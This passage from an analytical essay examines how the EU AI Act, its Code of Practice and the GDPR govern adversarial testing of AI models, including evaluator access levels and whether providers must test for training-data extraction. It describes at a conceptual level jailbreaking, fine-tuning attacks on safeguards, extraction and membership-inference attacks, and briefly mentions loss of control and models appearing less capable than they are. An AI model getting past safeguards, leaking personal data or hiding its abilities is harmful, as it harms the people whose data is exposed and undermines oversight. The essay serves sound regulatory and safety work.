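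Appendix 3.3 covers the testing of safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. The more a provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. A provider might conclude that a model can explain how to exploit the hospital software but that a filter will block the answer. Its testers then have to attack the filter and consider whether it will still work after attackers have had time to study it.

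### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It gives three possible indications of this expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, the design of an evaluation method that other researchers have reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field.

The teams also need adequate access to the model. Depending on the test, this can include its internal activity, its raw scores for each token, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should receive information such as the system prompt, earlier results and relevant training data.

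The Code treats at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is guidance, not a fixed minimum, and some outside evaluators have had only about a week. Testers must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

### Independent evaluators

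Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the provider's own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or managerially. They need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they see.

A provider may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, the provider must foresee no materially different scenario, and no known difference between the models may materially increase the risk. The reference model must itself have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The second case is when the provider starts looking early and still finds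 nobody suitable, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is stricter than the wording of the Act about who does the testing, since Recital 114 allows testing to be internal or external, as appropriate. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that testing by its own staff is enough. The AI Office would probably disagree, because the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls outside evaluators a key element of assessing systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b), although that provision does not mention them.

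### What the AI Office gets to read

The provider reports on all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must normally give the AI Office in unredacted form by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the provider must justify releasing the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 7.3 requires the report to include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and the testers' access and resources. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This comparison is useful because a model that appears safe only behind its filters could become dangerous once someone gets past them. The report must also describe the safeguards and their limitations.

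For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These let an official see what a test involved and notice, for example, that a script had counted polite evasions as failures. Five samples are far too few to check the results. If the scoring had missed a leak in 1% of the outputs, five random samples would include at least one of those leaks only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

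The public sees much less, because providers must publish summaries only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny.

### Protection for outside testers after release

Testing continues after the model is on the market. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here. Providers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

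A signatory may not train its models on evaluators' prompts without permission, or retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure and must not disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

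Another condition is that evaluators must not intentionally access confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as they legally can. This is awkward for extraction research, because a successful attack may produce real people's details. Ilse Varga posted on a forum and may never have used the model, so it is unclear whether her number counts as user data. The protection appears to cover only evaluators whom the provider has admitted, so an independent researcher who extracts her number through the public chat window cannot rely on it.

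### How much access is appropriate?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define "appropriate" access more precisely. It proposes three levels of access and matches each to one of the standards in the glossary's definition.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
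| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, versions without refusal training, filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards, summary of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over sampling and token probabilities | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
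| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity and gradients, and custom training objectives | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the levels also suit extraction tests quite well. A tester with AL1 could ask for Ilse's number after removing the model's refusals. With AL2, the tester could rank candidate numbers by probability. Charnock and colleagues' fullest grade of information includes controlled searches of the training data, which could confirm that "555 0142" came from the forum post.

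Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, suitable for minor updates and models with low systemic risk. This seems too generous to providers for a major release. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 require evaluations and elicitation that are at least state of the art, and the appendix gives fine-tuning as an example technique. It is hard to see how testers without AL2 could meet that standard. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could provide AL2 today. They also acknowledge that they had only public information about current practice, and that the Code leaves room for disagreement about which level a given model needs.

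The Commission may get more access for its own evaluations than the Code gives outside testers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would entitle the Commission to the model's parameters, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

### Who counts as qualified and independent?

The AI Office has begun to work out how to judge outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the evaluators providers engage, not those the Commission appoints for its own investigations. Experts from 19 organisations took part online on 15 July 2026, and the AI Office published its report on 21 October.

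The AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the provider. Participants were broadly positive but asked for clarifications and raised concerns, including about how to score financial and managerial independence. A small testing company, for example, may earn much of its income from the few providers whose models it tests. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops, so the scores are not yet a settled legal test.

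A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, uses this term for independent evaluators who get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training. Participants will discuss whether such evaluators should see training data and records of the model's use inside the company, how long they should stay, and when a provider may redact or delay what they publish. They may also consider rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods, since people who spend months inside a company can lose some of their independence.

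### Vagueness, cost and self-set criteria

The most common complaint is that the Code is vague. Appendix 3 repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which a provider and the AI Office could read very differently, so a provider cannot yet tell from the Code how much red-teaming is enough. Its drafters would answer that fixed numbers of prompts or hours would soon be out of date, and the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the measures on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk by analysing their wording, context and purpose, and turns one of them into a detailed checklist. Appendix 3 could benefit from the same treatment.

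A more practical objection is the burden on providers. Charnock and colleagues accept that outside testing takes up staff time, may delay a release and could expose trade secrets. A model may also change so much during a 20-day test that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators saw. They reply that providers can give access through controlled interfaces or on their own premises, use confidentiality agreements and appoint one person to coordinate the work. The Code limits the burden by letting providers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and by allowing small companies to write shorter reports. Four weeks of testing seems a modest demand for a model that took months to train, though the delay matters more to a company whose competitor is about to release something similar.

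The objection that providers set their own criteria is harder to answer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that important value judgements pass as technical decisions. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is cautious, because it may overstate the model's abilities. But another provider could count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that providers would have to explain each judgement and officials could compare them.

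Providers must define their risk tiers in advance, but a signatory may later update its Framework, including the tiers, if it records what it changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET's partial answer, that defining tiers in advance prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, therefore overstates the protection. The AI Office can still see from these updates when a provider has moved a tier, and can ask whether the reason was better evidence or a model that had come too close to the old tier.

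## Does the AI Act require tests for leaks of personal data?

The AI Act does not expressly require any provider to test a general-purpose model for leaks of personal data. The Code of Practice largely leaves each signatory to decide whether leakage is a systemic risk that it must test for. A signatory can skip the test if it decides that leakage is not such a risk, but the AI Office can ask how it reached that decision.

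### Four fixed risks and a list of examples

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists the four risks that every signatory must assess. The first is that a model helps someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. The second is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, when a model helps someone carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, when someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

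Leakage of training data is not among the four risks and does not fit well under any of them. Extraction is an attack on the model, so it fits poorly under cyber offence, which covers attacks that people carry out using a model. A fraudster could use leaked details to personalise messages, but harmful manipulation concerns the persuasion, wherever the details came from.

Appendix 1.1 divides risks into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, discrimination, damage to the environment, and "privacy and the protection of personal data". Signatories to the Code of Practice must draw on these examples when they list risks that could be systemic. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and keep the ones they judge to be systemic.

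A provider therefore has to consider privacy but may drop it after analysis. Even a provider that keeps privacy on its list might not test for extraction, because models can put privacy at risk in other ways. For example, a capable model might infer Ilse Varga's address from her photographs and anonymous posts, even if the address never appeared in its training data. A provider could test for this kind of inference without testing for memorisation.

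The Model Report must describe how the provider identified its systemic risks, and the provider must keep a record of its key decisions for the AI Office. The Code does not expressly require a written reason for each risk that the provider drops, so an official may have to ask the provider why it left out leakage.

### Is extraction a systemic risk?

The definition of systemic risk in the European Commission's *Article 3* has three parts, which Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code calls essential characteristics. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the companies that build on it and their customers.

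Extraction can meet the last two requirements fairly easily. Under the definition, the market impact can come from a model's reach or from negative effects on fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both privacy and personal data. Thousands of companies may build on one model, so a prompt that extracts data through one product may also work on many others.

Appendix 1.2.2 adds six contributing characteristics, and large-scale leakage could have most of them. The risk grows with the number of users. Harm can occur within hours of someone publishing a working prompt, and a single attacker can harm many people. Leaked passwords could lead to further attacks. The harm is also hard to reverse, since nobody can take back details that strangers have copied. These characteristics can support a case that a risk is systemic, but they cannot replace an essential characteristic.

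The difficulty is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models, but small and old models leak training data too. For example, researchers extracted names and telephone numbers from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is far smaller than current models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) strengthen this objection. They let a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities. By that reasoning, a small model that leaked a million health records would pose no systemic risk, and it is hard to see why the same leak from a larger model should count as a systemic risk. The Commission also expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve, so a model could fall below it in a few years while its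 parameters still held the same records.

One reply is that a strict reading of "specific" would exclude too much. Small models can also write persuasive lies or help with simple cyberattacks, yet manipulation and cyber offence are on the Code's fixed list. Samwald and colleagues avoid the problem by describing these risks at a level that requires powerful models, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. Several of the examples in Appendix 1.1, including discrimination and illegal content, also arise with weaker models. But those examples are only candidates for the list, so including them does not prove that they meet the definition.

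The Code's rules on acceptable risk also make it easier to fit leakage into the Code, though they do not remove the requirement in the Act. For risks outside the fixed four, Measure 4.1 lets a signatory use other criteria if capability-based risk tiers are unsuitable, so a provider could set a maximum rate of successful extractions instead. The drafters evidently expected capabilities to be a poor measure of some systemic risks.

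The most sensible reading is that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if those capabilities add something substantial to it. Simple regurgitation would then not qualify, because a model needs no advanced ability to complete "call Ilse Varga on" with a number it has memorised. The risk might qualify if a model could combine a name from one document, a rare diagnosis from another and a home town from a third into a profile that no single document contained. The case for inclusion would also be stronger if the most advanced models memorised far more than others. Even then, a provider could answer that size and training data caused the leak, not the model's capabilities.

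The Code does not settle whether signatories must test for leaks of personal data. When the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, they must interpret it in good faith in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The severity of a serious leak is a reason to require a test, but the definition is a reason not to. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The Commission's view would guide enforcement, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

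### Two invented cases

In the first case, a provider's red-teamer recovers the contact details of 300 people from old forum posts. In the second, a developer has accidentally trained a widely used model on hospital letters about two million patients, and someone publishes a method that recovers the letters in bulk.

| Essential characteristic | 300 contact details | Health records in bulk |
|---|---|---|
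| Specific to high-impact capabilities | No, if the model merely repeats text | Doubtful, unless advanced capabilities add substantially to the leak |
| Significant impact on the EU market | No | Yes, through the effect on fundamental rights |
| Impact can spread at scale | No significant impact to spread | Yes, through products built on the model |

The first leak is not a systemic risk, although it could breach data protection law. But more than those 300 people may be affected. Suppose the red-teamer tried the opening lines of 10,000 posts, chosen at random from the two million in the training data that contain contact details, and 3% of the attempts succeeded. The same method could then recover details from about 60,000 posts, and the provider should use that estimate to assess the risk.

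The second leak would be serious, but on a strict reading the Act would not have required the provider to test for it. A provider that knows its training data include medical records would still be unwise to rely on that reading, because the AI Office might well take a broader view and an extraction test costs little compared with a possible fine. The provider should also keep leakage on its list even if an output filter blocks the records. The European Commission does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules because it has safeguards, since the underlying risk still needs assessment, and the same reasoning applies to the filter.

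The Act itself defines systemic risk, so a company that has not signed the Code would have to answer the same question without the Code's list of examples.

### Confidentiality attacks on high-risk systems

Article 15(5) comes closer to naming extraction. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to address AI-specific weaknesses. Their technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks". The article does not define this term, but its ordinary meaning covers an attack that recovers private training data.

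Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, using a model trained on 50,000 old CVs. If a user can get the software to print a former applicant's CV, the company has a problem under Article 15(5), even if the model is small and only one CV leaks, because the article applies whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. The article requires protective measures and does not mention an extraction test, but the company could hardly show that its measures work without attacking the software. The article requires these measures "where appropriate", which gives companies some room to do less, for instance if their training data contain nothing confidential.

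Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that Articles 15 and 55 demand resilience against disruptions to performance. Extraction doesn't fit that reading well, because software can rank job applicants accurately while leaking their CVs. The first sentence of Article 15(5) supports the reading, since it concerns attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. But Article 15(5) also lists "confidentiality attacks", a term that would add little if it excluded the theft of confidential data, so the better view is that the provision covers extraction.

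However, the article covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to the garden centre's chatbot. The duty falls on the system's provider, which may have built the system on another company's model. Such a provider can test for leaks of the CVs it added, but it usually has no access to the model's original training data.

Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable after delays to technical standards and national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according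 to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the same dates for Article 15 itself, citing the amended Article 113.

### Why the cybersecurity duty does not fill the gap

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model that leaks its training data is arguably not secure. Commitment 6 of the Code is narrower and concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

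The measures in Appendix 4 match that aim. They include encrypting the parameters, restricting who can enter data centres, and vetting staff. The appendix also calls for frequent red-teaming of the provider's network and physical access controls. A provider could therefore carry out two red-teaming programmes, one for dangerous capabilities and one for security, without trying to extract personal data from the model.

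Some of these measures could incidentally help protect training data. For example, the Code suggests limiting the rate of outputs from interfaces with access to unreleased parameters, which would slow someone trying to extract training data through them. But the security commitment ends once the provider publishes the parameters for download, which also makes extraction easier.

### Would a mass leak be a serious incident?

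Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, but the European Commission applies its four categories of harm to general-purpose models. Personal data leaks come closest to the third category, "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", because the GDPR imposes such obligations.

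The category does not require the infringement to be serious, so read literally it could include an unlawful leak of Ilse's number alone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) rejects such a broad reading for high-risk systems, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Under the draft, an infringement would be reportable only if it significantly interferes with Charter rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises people's insurance premiums without their consent.

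This draft does not cover incidents with general-purpose models, but the Commission would probably want a similar threshold for them. The leak of 300 contact details would then fall below it. Bulk recovery of health records would almost certainly exceed it if the leak infringed data protection law. The provider would have to report the health records leak even if it had reasonably concluded that extraction was not a systemic risk, because the definition of a serious incident does not require a link to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a model without systemic risk would have no duty to report under Article 55.

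The deadline for reporting a leak depends on how the provider classifies it. Under the Code, a provider has 15 days after learning of its model's involvement to submit an initial report on an infringement of fundamental rights. It has only five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters. Deliberate extraction of millions of records could reasonably count as both, so a cautious provider would report within five days. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the prompts that produced the leak and any safeguards that failed. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

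If a red-teamer discovers an extraction method before anyone has misused it, the discovery may count as what the Code calls a near miss, a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider incidents and near misses, including those they know of from similar models, when they list possible systemic risks. They may also have to update their Model Report. A large leak from one company's model could therefore force its competitors to reconsider their reasons for not testing their own.

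## What does data protection law expect a provider to test?

The GDPR does not mention AI models, and its clearest testing duty, in Article 32, concerns the security of personal data. That duty covers a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. It does if someone could realistically recover a person's details, such as a telephone number, from the parameters. Every organisation that stores or runs the model is then handling that person's data and owes them certain duties. Otherwise, the model is anonymous and falls outside the GDPR, although the GDPR still applied to its training. A provider that claims its model is anonymous must prove it, and in most cases this includes testing the model with attacks.

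### Two likelihoods

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Ireland's authority asked for the opinion because the others had no common position on when a model is anonymous. The opinion is not legislation, but the EDPB can issue a binding decision to an authority that departs from it.

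Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, information is anonymous if nobody can identify a person from it using "all the means reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB applies this test to parameters. Training data can remain "absorbed" in them as mathematical objects that look nothing like the original text, and information still relates to a person when only software can read it. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Authorities must judge other models case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for any person whose data went into the training:

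- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The EDPB puts no figure on "insignificant", but an average is not enough, because the likelihood must be insignificant for any individual. Suppose a provider trains a model on records about two million people, and attackers can recover 0.01% of them. Each person could face a risk of one in 10,000, or the details of 200 people could come out every time while everyone else is safe. Memorisation tends to be closer to the second case, since it affects repeated and unusual records most. A random sample of 1,000 people would miss all 200 about 90% of the time, so testers have to look for the records most at risk.

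Whether a means is "reasonably likely" to be used depends on the training data, how the provider releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, the cost and time involved, and current and foreseeable technology. The EDPB also wants providers to consider people who were never supposed to have the model. It accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a publicly available one. But the assessment must still consider direct access to the model, so tests through a chat window alone cannot establish that the model is anonymous.

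### Which attacks, and how many?

The EDPB names several attacks that structured testing could cover:

- attribute inference, which deduces an unknown detail about a person
- membership inference
- exfiltration, a term it leaves undefined but which normally means getting data out without permission
- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model's outputs towards its inputs
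- reconstruction of training records

The list describes the field as of December 2024. It is not compulsory, and a provider may use other methods if they protect people equally well.

The EDPB says authorities should look at the "scope, frequency, quantity and quality" of the tests, but it sets no minimum for any of these. This leaves much the same uncertainty as the word "appropriate" in the Code of Practice. The EDPB is clearer that withstanding a well-known attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack.

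The file should record who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what the results were. The EDPB also suggests including the assumptions about attackers, the ratio of training data to parameters, and measurements of how likely re-identification is. The GDPR's accountability principle requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. If the authority cannot confirm from the file that the provider took effective measures, it may find a breach of this principle even if the model leaks nothing.

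### The French guidance

In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued practical guidance on applying the opinion (CNIL, 2025). Under the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse whether the GDPR applies to the resulting model. In most cases, the documentation of this analysis must include the results of re-identification attacks.

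Warning signs indicate when the attacks are necessary. Some concern the data, such as names and exact addresses, duplicates, or rare records. Others concern the model, such as many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), fine-tuning on personal data, or training without differential privacy (which limits the influence of any one record). The ability to generate text is also a sign, as are successful attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model learns to recognise household appliances from electricity readings, and only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance. The model may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that they were in the data.

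A general-purpose language model trained on unfiltered web pages shows several of these signs, and the CNIL gives such a model as an example of one that needs testing. Probably no provider of a well-known chatbot could claim that its model is anonymous without running the attacks.

The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Once an attack succeeds, the provider can either stop and assume that every type of training data is equally easy to extract, or continue testing to work out the risk for each type. In the guidance's example, a hospital pre-trains a model on public text, fine-tunes it on medical reports, and finds that simple prompts extract personal data that was in the public text. If the hospital stops there, it must treat the medical reports as equally exposed. Further tests might show that the reports are much better protected, in which case the hospital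 would need different safeguards.

The CNIL's list of attacks largely follows the EDPB's. It leaves out attribute inference and adds a measurement of how much the model's architecture can memorise.

A provider can also build a guarded system around a model that is not anonymous, for example by blocking access to the parameters and filtering the outputs. The CNIL accepts that using such a system may fall outside the GDPR, but the provider must then always test the system against attacks, which may include attempts to access the model inside. The provider should repeat its analysis regularly as attacks improve.

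### PANAME

Few companies have the expertise to run these attacks. According to the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteer testers, the research is scattered, much of the published code needs heavy adaptation, and no common framework exists for the tests. To address this, the CNIL began developing a software library called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) in June 2025 with France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit for digital regulation and a research project led by the institute Inria. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the date of the first public version.

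The open-source library PANAME audits a model in five steps: connecting to the model, setting up the data, running the attacks, measuring the risk and producing a report. It offers membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction attacks, with or without access to the model's internals, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. About thirty companies tried it before release. Its makers warn that a negative result cannot definitively exclude a leak, so a PANAME report is useful evidence for the file but does not certify anonymity.

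An extraction test can involve processing personal data, because a successful one shows the tester real people's details. In the trial of PANAME, the CNIL treated the tests as scientific research. Participants still had to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, restrict access, keep a record of their operations, and make no decisions about individuals based on the results. A provider testing a commercial model may not be able to rely on the research rules, but the same precautions would still be sensible.

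### Hamburg's objection

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a very different view in July 2024. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argued that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one is not processing under the GDPR. People's rights would cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken the law in training it.

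The paper argues on technical grounds that a model holds only tokens and learned relationships between them, none of which points to a particular person. The Court of Justice has treated codes such as IP addresses as personal data, but those codes are attached to someone's device or property. The paper also argues that a name in an output does not prove that the model stored it, because the model generates its text anew, and that extraction attacks may take disproportionate effort.

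The argument about tokens is weak. The tokens "555", "01" and "42" mean nothing separately, but the same is true of the bits of an ordinary file on a disk. The question is whether a practicable procedure puts the tokens back together beside Ilse's name, and the EDPB's point about encoded information covers this situation.

The point about outputs is a fair warning against reading too much into a single answer, but it does not show that models store nothing. A random guess at a seven-digit number is right once in ten million attempts, or once in 10,000 if the first three digits are a known local prefix. Chance is a poor explanation if a model repeatedly gives Ilse's correct number in reply to her name and the tester hasn't supplied it.

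Hamburg's best argument is the effort needed to extract personal data, but that effort varies from model to model, so the argument cannot support a rule for all of them. The EDPB cites research in which reasonable means were enough to extract personal data from some models, and notes that users can also come across such data by accident. Hamburg may well be right about a particular model, but finding out requires testing that model.

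Hamburg's position does reflect a practical concern. On the EDPB's view, a few memorised telephone numbers can bring a model with billions of parameters under the GDPR for every company that hosts it. The CNIL's approach to guarded systems eases that burden for companies that can control access, but it does little for a provider that publishes its model's parameters.

### Whose means of identification count?

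The Court of Justice has since ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

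The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, so the test was whether the SRB could identify them, regardless of whether Deloitte could. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

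By the same logic, one model could contain personal data for its provider, which can search the training data, but not for a garden centre that uses it through a filtered API. The ruling is of limited help to the garden centre, though, because anyone who reads Ilse's name beside her number can identify her, whereas the shareholders' codes were meaningless without the key. The ruling matters more for a model trained on hospital letters that use patient numbers instead of names.

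The ruling also does not let a provider of open-weight models ignore others' ability to identify people. The Court restated its earlier case law, under which impersonal data can become personal when the holder makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned.

### The proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Millendorf, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, the draft would add three sentences to the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient can. Similarly, under a draft recital in a Council of the EU (2026) working document, data passed to a third party that has the means to identify someone would be personal "only for" that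 party. A provider of open-weight models could then argue that it need not test against attacks that only people who download the models can carry out.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. In February 2026, a leaked compromise text for the member states no longer included it, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. Austria welcomed the return to the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing a new one, according to the comments in the Council of the EU document.

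The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or similar identifiers). In early December 2026 the Council still had to reach agreement with the European Parliament, so the existing definition and the EDPB's test still applied. A proposal in another Council of the EU document would move the phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" from a recital into a new Article 29a and have the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. This would give the current test a firmer legal basis.

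### What copyright rulings can show

Courts have also considered, in copyright disputes, what a model's parameters contain. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in answer to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values.

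A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. The main remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. The court held that it was not, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

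The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court saw the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. In London, Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer had made it, even if it held no copies, and the judge rejected that reading of the British statute. Neither court decided what every model contains, and both were courts of first instance.

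*GEMA* weakens Hamburg's argument, since the court accepted that a model can contain a text even if it is stored only as probabilities. But famous lyrics appear on many web pages, while Ilse's post may appear on only one, so the finding about the lyrics is little evidence that a model contains her number.

Copyright and data protection also cover different things. Copyright protects an author's expression. If a model wrote "Ilse is giving away tomato plants, and her number is 555 0142", it would probably not infringe copyright in her post, but it would still disclose her data. A model can therefore contain a great deal of personal data even if it contains no infringing copies. For the same reason, *Getty* would be a poor defence for a provider accused of leaking photographs of private individuals, and as a British judgment it does not bind EU authorities anyway.

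### If the model is not anonymous

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk, including a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating" them. This duty applies to the garden centre that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails, even though the AI Act's testing duty does not.

The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) recommends security audits that simulate common attacks on the system. It also warns that an attacker may find it easier to reach the training data through an ordinary software flaw than through membership inference. A provider with a small budget should therefore reserve some of it for examining the server that holds the training files, rather than spend it all on testing prompts.

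Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The CNIL strongly recommends one for an AI system that meets two of its criteria, which include sensitive data, large-scale collection, data about vulnerable people, and innovative technology. Most models trained on scraped web pages would meet at least two. Extraction tests provide measured rates for an assessment that might otherwise rely on guesswork.

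If someone extracts personal data, the provider must consider whether a data breach has occurred. It must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A controlled test by authorised staff is probably not a breach in itself, but the CNIL still expects the provider to close the vulnerability and, where possible, find out whether anyone has already exploited it. A provider that had documented a sound analysis may avoid blame if an unforeseeable new attack later succeeds.

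Ilse also has rights against the provider. If she asks what the model holds about her, the CNIL expects the provider to investigate and to give her any outputs that contain her data. If the provider can neither confirm nor rule out that the model has memorised her details, it should tell her so.

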